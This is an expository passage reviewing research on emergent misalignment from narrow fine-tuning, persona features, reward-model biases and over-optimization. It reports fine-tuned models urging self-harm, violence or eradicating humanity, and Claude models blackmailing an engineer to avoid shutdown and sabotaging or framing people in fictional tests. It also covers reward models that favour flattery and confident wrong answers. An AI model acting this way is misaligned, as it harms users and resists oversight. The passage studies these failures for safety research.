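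Some of the gain may come from a narrower category, which leaves less to disagree about. Under the long definitions, as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment. Long definitions also require a capable model. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, often reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed, for example by treating fictional characters as real victims. The strongest models still disagreed on 191 judgments, and in most of those the researchers checked, each model cited a different provision of the same document.

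*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives a general reason why some disagreement will remain. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that rules for interpreting rules contain general terms that need interpretation too. He et al. tried such rules on their models, for example by telling them to read everything narrowly. This usually reduced disagreement, though the amount depended on the rule.

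What a model has already learned about a word may also interfere with a definition it is given. *KoAGE* (2026) tested whether models can tell how new Korean words were formed. When given definitions, the models did better on words coined after their training data ended than on earlier ones. *KoAGE* attributes this to the models' existing analysis of familiar words, which even a correct definition didn't override. This is only indirect evidence, because the models were analyzing words rather than following instructions.

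Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement about it by changing what it requires. He et al. had a model revise the rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture. The new version, that a response must not "promote or condone" it, reduced disagreement by about 90%. A soup recipe clearly complies with the new rule but might break the old one, which could be read as requiring active opposition. Yet most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. The 90% figure comes from one model told to interpret the rule in twelve ways, so it doesn't show that different models would agree.

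### Examples and coined words

Examples can convey a concept that is hard to define. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt instead of training a new word. The examples worked quite well for Gemini 2.5 Pro but far less well for the small Gemma model.

A coined word is most useful when no ordinary word fits. One of the team's concepts was "more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer", which no English adjective expresses. Gemma met this requirement 28% of the time with examples in the prompt and 67% with a trained word. For plain short answers, the examples did better, at 92% against 74%. When the user leaves out the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words controlled a model better than a common form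 of fine-tuning with the same data and settings.

In their earlier argument against automatic convergence, Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that ordinary language can already describe any concept. They reply that a long description is cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, while a single word like "house" combines easily, as in "houseboat". The later plug-in results give the objection some support, because descriptions in ordinary English came within nine points of the trained words on average.

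A coined word is also ambiguous if its examples are, just as "fragile" was in the warehouse. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) defines its words with matched pairs of contrasting answers, and trains them in questions about a trait as well as in requests. This training can remove an ambiguity only if at least one pair contrasts the two possible meanings.

### Clarifying questions

A system can also ask what the user means. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes requests that need clarification from those that don't. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it prepares to send Daniel $30, the instruction was clear and the agent should correct its action. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, reject it or report it. The context doesn't show which the user wants,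 so the agent should ask before doing anything that is hard to undo.

Asking for clarification works only if the system notices that an instruction has more than one reading. The warehouse system has no reason to ask what "fragile" means if its own category gives a clear answer for every box. A useful question would be about a case where two readings differ, such as whether to set aside a vase in a plain box. Berlin and Swanda look for such cases by running models from different companies on the same conversations and passing their disagreements to a person. But if all the models judge fragility by the printed warning, they will agree about the vase, and the case will not reach a person.

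## How training examples generalize along the model's categories

A manager who can't define "fragile" can show the system which boxes to set aside. Developers do something similar when they fine-tune a language model on requests paired with the answers they want. But the model may generalize from these examples to a different category that also contains them, which can be much broader or narrower than the one the developer intended.

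### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. A developer would call these examples "insecure code". When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour beyond the narrow training task "emergent misalignment".

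The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites these figures to show how much the rate depends on the questions. The rate also depends on the scoring. In most studies, a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is still coherent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

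The effect also depends on the context in which the code appears. When users in the training examples requested the same flawed code for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned base models and varied who appeared to have written the code. The probability of a misaligned answer was 58% when the conversation format attributed the flawed code to an "assistant" and 6% when it attributed the code to a second user. With secure code, the probability was below 3% in both formats.

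### Old bird names

The same kind of spread occurs with harmless examples. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model answers with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. In a similar experiment, training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made a model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes, gave partisan answers to political questions.

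Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by comparing personas, or sets of behaviours, that the model could adopt:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) · P(persona)

Suppose a modern persona would give an old bird name 1% of the time and a nineteenth-century persona 50% of the time. Ten examples with old names then favour the nineteenth-century persona by 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷ to 1. But a persona that is nineteenth-century only when asked about birds would also give an old name 50% of the time. No number of bird examples can distinguish it from the persona that is always nineteenth-century, so the choice between them depends on the last term, the prior.

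The researchers suggest that the prior, an inductive bias, comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1's pretraining data includes many texts with nineteenth-century speakers but presumably none with a speaker who is modern on every subject except birds. The researchers also cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, which found that, for the same performance on the training examples, confining the bad behaviour to medicine required larger weights than letting it spread. They offer this explanation after the fact and have no general theory that predicts how a model will generalize from a new set of examples.

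### Inference or side effect

Researchers disagree about why training on one topic changes a model's answers on others. According to the inference explanation, the examples are evidence about their author. Someone who hides flaws in code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the model starts to write as a malicious author would on any topic. According to the side-effect explanation, training makes whatever changes to the network lower the loss on the examples, and some of those changes also affect unrelated answers.

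*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends a version of the inference explanation. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a developer can try to predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. This accounts for the security course, since giving flawed code to a teacher who asks for it isn't a sign of malice.

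Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features that fit this explanation (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and got broad misalignment every time. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that the model already had a representation of the broad behaviour.

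They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features. One feature that became more active after the training also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. Strengthening one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

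Researchers chose these features by comparing models before and after the harmful training, so the features may show how a model expresses misalignment without explaining why it spread. Nadaf therefore extracted a candidate feature from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any such training. The model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the differences in activations reflected how the speaker was described. In each of four fields, Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model represents recklessness in much the same way in all four fields.

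Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to other questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the representation exists before the harmful training and is needed for misalignment to develop, as the inference explanation predicts. But removing the representation also eliminated the behaviour that the examples taught, which fell from 90% of answers to zero. A model that can't represent a reckless adviser may be unable to learn to give reckless advice on any topic. If so, the experiment doesn't show why reckless advice spreads from one topic to others.

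The results also come from a single model, in which the contrast that best supports the inference explanation did not appear. After Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code was labelled educational. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, the direction of the first training step.

Two other studies complicate the idea that the model adopts one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona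 features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial requests and answers with the same content did. Training on text about villains evidently has less effect than training on examples in which the assistant talks like one, which fits the large difference the "assistant" label made for base models.

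### Which requests count as alike

Misalignment spreads unevenly, although the inference explanation suggests that a change of character should show up everywhere. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to requests for the same task than to requests on the same subject. After training on bad medical advice, a model may therefore be more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. A developer who thinks of the training set as "medical" might miss this by checking only the model's other medical answers.

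Part of this pattern could come from the tests, since a request for a summary leaves little room for an answer that is both harmful and coherent. To control for this, the researchers trained a small network on artificial sequences. Each task had two answers, such as the last or the first item of a sequence, and they arbitrarily designated one as "misaligned". After training on that answer for one combination of task and subject, the network still gave misaligned answers for other combinations, again more when they shared the task than when they shared the subject. These data contain no malicious authors, so at least some of this spread can arise without anything like a character.

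Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that similarity to the training examples explains emergent misalignment better than personas do. For 822 user prompts, they measured how far the original model's representation of each prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. Prompting a model to play an evil persona did not produce this pattern.

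The correlation is probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues report the result from the network layer where it was best. For three of the four training sets, but not for insecure code, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the examples, which could account for some of the effect.

Work on the training process also gives the side-effect explanation some support. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No schedule noticeably reduced broad misalignment without increasing training loss. They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, even though a well-regarded chemistry answer is little evidence of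 a malicious author.

Both explanations could be partly right. A model may represent a reckless adviser and apply that representation most strongly to requests that resemble the ones it trained on. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods.

### Is this category divergence?

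People also infer character from conduct. A homeowner who finds that a builder hid faulty wiring behind a wall will probably not trust that builder's advice about money. If a model generalizes this way, it is using a human category, "untrustworthy person", and the developer's mistake was to think of the examples only as code. Wang and colleagues similarly note that people describe the training task and its broad effect with different concepts. Marks and colleagues compare the security-course result to raising a child. Praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting, whereas praise for actual bullying teaches the child to bully.

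That comparison works less well for the bird names. The model's generalization is reasonable for texts but wrong for people. Someone alive today who uses only old bird names is probably fond of old books and knows that there are 50 states, while a text that uses only old names probably dates from the nineteenth century.

The format of the examples also affects how a model generalizes from them. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as functions in a computer program, keeping the content the same, and made similar changes to other training sets. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A person would probably judge someone who gives dangerous medical advice just as harshly if the advice came in a program.

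Emergent misalignment therefore seems to combine an inference that people would recognize with groupings they would not. To separate the two, researchers could show people the training examples, ask them to predict how the examples' author would answer the other questions, and compare their predictions with the model's answers.

Developers can also change what the examples imply. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that writing insecure code becomes evidence of following instructions. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained this way does not become broadly misaligned. Betley, Cocola and colleagues point out that the developer has to know which generalization to prevent, and few would foresee that training a model on old bird names could make it act as if it were in the 19th century.

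Earlier training also affects how a model generalizes from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

### Examples that generalize too narrowly

Examples can also teach less than the developer intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the relevant safety training used ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The developers wanted the model to behave well in general, but what it had learned in chats did not fully carry over to the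 tests. Adding tools that no task needed to the chat-based training and varying the background instructions led to a small but significant improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

To reduce misbehavior in the tests, the researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained the model only on transcripts in which it did not use them. For a second dataset, they instructed the model to think about ethics and openness, which added ethical reasoning to its answers, and removed the instruction before training. In a third dataset, users facing dilemmas asked for advice, and the model gave considered answers in line with Anthropic's constitution. This dataset contained no scenarios like the tests. The table shows how often Claude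 Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

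A low score on these tests did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the model trained on the advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose actual training included such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

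Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The advice set changed both the situations and the answers, so the comparison alone can't establish this. But misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, so the unusual situations were not enough without the rewritten answers. The rewriting may have improved other things besides the reasoning, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

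The persona explanation is plausible. An assistant that refuses to blackmail someone without saying why may have scruples, or it may only avoid blackmail in scenarios of this kind. A thoughtful explanation of why blackmail is wrong is more likely to come from an assistant with scruples.

It is still unclear why training on insecure code affects other behaviour so readily when training on refusals doesn't. One possible reason is that the model already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so further examples of good behaviour required little change. Code with hidden flaws was very different from the original assistant's answers, so learning to produce it required a larger change.

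## How reward models inherit and amplify divergences

A manager who can neither define "fragile" nor find good examples can still say which of two loads the system has sorted better. Language model developers rely heavily on comparisons like this to train a reward model, which then scores far more answers than people could compare. People usually make the comparisons, but the reward model starts out as a pretrained model, so what it learns from the comparisons depends on the representation it already has.

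### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a scoring head. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives the common form:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the model's representation of a prompt and an answer, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The result is a single number, the reward.

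Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's actual choice. If A scores two points more than B, the model gives A a probability of 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B.

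Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

### When two cues explain the same pairs

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is both more accurate and better formatted. The comparisons then can't show which of the two people cared about. If only the scoring head is trainable and its weights start at zero, each step changes them by a multiple of

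(1 − P) · (h_A − h_B)

where A is the preferred answer and P is the probability the model gave it. Say that better formatting moves the representation by 3 in one direction and greater accuracy moves it by 1 in another. Every step is then a multiple of (3, 1), so the weights end up in that ratio. Formatting contributes 3 × 3 = 9 parts of the difference in score, and accuracy contributes 1 × 1 = 1 part. A well-formatted wrong answer will beat a badly formatted right one.

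Training normally adjusts the rest of the network too, so real cases are less simple, but a cue that is already prominent in the pretrained representation is still easier to learn. A reward model that relies on formatting here has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but isn't what the designer meant. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat biases towards long, agreeable or flattering answers as cases of the same problem.

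Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the pretrained model affects the reward model built from it. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same comparisons. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 25 medium-sized reward models were 69.3% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

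Some of those disagreements may have been between equally good answers. However, reward models with a different pretraining seed also scored the chosen answers clearly lower than those with the same seed did. Small random differences in pretraining had therefore affected what the reward models rewarded, and the held-out pairs did not reveal this.

A cue can damage a reward model even if it matches the preferred answer in only most pairs. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), researchers added the same flattering opening to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the opening, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. A standard reward model trained on these pairs lost 11.4 points on test data of the same kind.

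More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways an irrelevant cue gets credit. Preferred answers may contain more of the cue on average, or the cue may tend to accompany something people care about, as length often accompanies thoroughness. Both depend on the kind of comparisons developers collect, not the number. The paper's proof covers a simplified version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

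### "Freedom" and "Love"

Reward models built on different families of pretrained models also score answers in recognizably different ways. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. It used exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question and so is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling might miss.

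The team had already used the method on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used a psychologists' dictionary of words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and communion, such as "family" and "friends". They asked 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. For the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing.

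The difference is relative, because both groups had more communion words (like "love") than agency words (like "freedom") among their top-scoring tokens. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before anyone had turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the two families directly with the score

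½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with size, so on this question the larger models of the two families were further apart.

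The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In other runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the models close together.

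A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and the gap between it and the one built on Llama remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models, which other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also still differed. Their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too.

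These runs are strong evidence that pretraining affects rewards, because the starting model was the only planned difference. They don't show that the models draw any category boundary differently, since two people can agree on what counts as freedom and love but disagree about which is greater. A test of boundaries would need borderline cases, such as whether each model rewards a blunt but friendly reply when the comparisons favoured polite ones. The study also has no human ranking for comparison, so it doesn't show which family's ranking is closer to people's.

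### Length, format and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. These features occur together in ordinary answers, so the researchers isolated each one by having a language model rewrite an answer to add more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that the side effects of rewriting applied to both.

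For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance.

A reward model can strongly prefer a feature without diverging from people. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but the general-purpose models tested as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

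In 2,500 of the training comparisons, people preferred the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Even the small imbalance for jargon could lead a reward model to prefer it often, because a model that adds a hundredth of a point for jargon will choose the jargon version whenever the two answers are otherwise equal. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

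To reduce the disagreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and added it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The training was meant to teach the model to ignore features such as lists, but it teaches the model to penalize them because the new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer.

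Moya and colleagues use ties to avoid this. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant cue, and each is equally likely to count as the winner. Ties push the model towards scoring both answers equally and have no effect once it does.

Some leading reward models have also been overcorrected for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on grade-school mathematics. An older model scored correct answers above incorrect ones far more often when the correct answer was long than when it was short. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

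All five reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. They scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with that phrase. On questions a model could otherwise answer correctly, it favored a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when a user suggested one, depending on the model. The right answers in these tests were known, so the scores were wrong even though people may also like confidence and agreement.

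### How selection amplifies a small error

A reward model with a mild bias can be right about most pairs and still have a large effect on the answers people get. Let an answer's quality q and an irrelevant cue s be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the reward be

r = q + 0.5s

If s is harmless, this reward scores the better of two random answers higher 85% of the time, which is more accurate than any reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons.

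Now a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The largest of 16 standard normal values averages about 1.77. The reward has a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.118 = 1.98. Quality accounts for 1/1.25 of this and the cue's own value for 0.5/1.25:

- gain in quality: 1.98 × 0.8 = 1.58
- gain in the cue: 1.98 × 0.4 = 0.79

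An answer with a cue value of 0.79 has more of the cue than 79% of ordinary answers. If the cue s is length, users will notice that the answers have become long-winded, although nobody asked for length and the reward model's bias toward it was only half as strong as its response to quality.

Whether this matters depends on what the cue costs. If each unit of s reduces an answer's value by c, selection changes the value by

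1.58 − 0.79c = 1.58 × (1 − 0.5c)

At c = 1, half of the gain remains. When c is above 2, 0.5c exceeds 1, and the selected answer is on average worse than one chosen at random.

Drawing more answers increases the gains in both quality and the cue. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the largest of N normal values grows roughly as √(2 ln N). With 256 answers, quality rises by about 2.5 and the cue by about 1.3, so the ratio is still two to one. In this example, then, whether selection helps or harms doesn't depend on the number of answers. If selection harms, an ordinary test would reveal the problem, because the reward model would also rank more than half of random pairs wrongly.

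RLHF can amplify a preference much more. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which a number β controls. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

In the Skywork comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. If they chose at that rate between answers that differed only in jargon, a perfectly fitted reward model would score the one with jargon higher by ln(0.544 / 0.456), or 0.18. If 10% of the original model's answers contain jargon, training with β at 1 raises the share to only 12%. Training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of jargon by about 5.8, which raises the share to 39%. For lists, which people chose 65.5% of the time, the same calculation with β at 0.1 raises the share from 10% to over 98%. The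 reward model in this example reproduces people's choices exactly, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the optimization.

Similar changes occur in actual training. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in one set of comparisons, but about half of the model's answers after RLHF. Summaries from a model trained to write them doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in its data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The increase in lists is more surprising, because the comparisons showed no general preference for them.

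Eisenstein and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of five reward models, hoping their errors would cancel out. This improved the results, especially when the five were pretrained with different seeds. But it did not prevent the lists or the long summaries, because all five shared those errors.

### When the highest scores are the least reliable

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, and this changes how strongly a high score indicates quality. Suppose the reward is quality plus an independent error, and compare an answer of quality 1 with one of quality 0. To reach a score of 6, the better answer needs an error of 5 and the worse one an error of 6. The table shows how many times as likely the better answer is to get a given score.

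| Distribution of errors | Score of 6 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 245 | about 300 million |
| Laplace (falls off exponentially) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed (falls off as 1/x⁴) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

When a reward model's errors are normally distributed, higher scores are stronger evidence of quality. When the errors are heavy-tailed, that evidence eventually fades as scores rise, because a huge score almost always means a huge error. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that when quality has an upper limit, the quality of the answer chosen by best-of-N selection approaches that limit as N grows if errors are normal, but levels off below it if they follow a Laplace distribution. They also proved that with heavy-tailed errors, quality may rise at first but eventually returns to the average for a randomly chosen answer.

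The usual RLHF penalty for diverging from the original model doesn't reliably prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful. It can do this by occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score. For example, if one answer in a thousand scores 10,000, that adds 10 to the average.

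The scores of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, and were close to normally distributed on text written by a language model. But the theory's reassuring result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

Normally distributed errors can be just as harmful if they are larger for wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model still ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time. But a wrong answer is about 4,700 times as likely as a correct one to score above 6, so picking the highest-scoring answer from a large enough sample will nearly always return a wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable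 Problems* (2026) derives this kind of failure. It is plausible in practice because some wrong answers are obvious nonsense, while others are more polished and confident than any correct answer.

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers it scores highest. When the top-scoring answer is selected from N samples, those are the answers that matter most. With N at 64, the selected answer comes from the highest-scoring 1% about half the time. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, selection reduced quality even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. They also proved that a flaw confined to a small fraction of the highest scores has little effect until N is about one divided by that fraction. A flaw in the top thousandth would therefore be hard to detect in a test with 32 answers, but it could largely determine which answer is selected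 from several thousand.

Failures of this kind seem uncommon at the scales tested. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 answers per question, and found few cases in which more answers led to worse results, all in code generation. In a separate experiment with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct selections showed no clear decline when one reward model saw both the question and the answer. When the same model saw only the answer, the share peaked at four answers and was six percentage points lower at 256.

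### Removing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models without retraining them. They averaged the representations of hedged answers and of direct answers, took the difference as a direction p of length 1, and removed it from every representation:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This substantially reduced the bias against uncertainty, and the same method worked for the length bias. Removing the length direction also raised the share of correct answers in best-of-64 selection on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%, which suggests that the length bias had not reduced accuracy much there. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders to look for removable features.

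Developers can also change the reward model's training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the surface of a preferred answer, such as its formatting or tone, while keeping its content. If the edit greatly changes the reward model's judgment of a pair, the method gives that pair less weight in the next training step. This raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on a hard set of comparisons, where surface cues tend to favour the wrong answer. The original model therefore did worse than chance, and the improved one only matched chance. On easy comparisons, both scored about 91%.

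When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard set fell to 38.5%. Whether a reward model learns a shortcut from a pair depends on what it has already learned, so developers can't simply filter out bad pairs in advance.

Even a correction that works as intended can cause a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had affected neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

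Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution": when one cue no longer raises the reward, optimization favors other cues correlated with it. A plausible explanation is that the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, so a short answer that sounds certain would still score well. The penalty may also have discouraged hedging more directly, because phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens.

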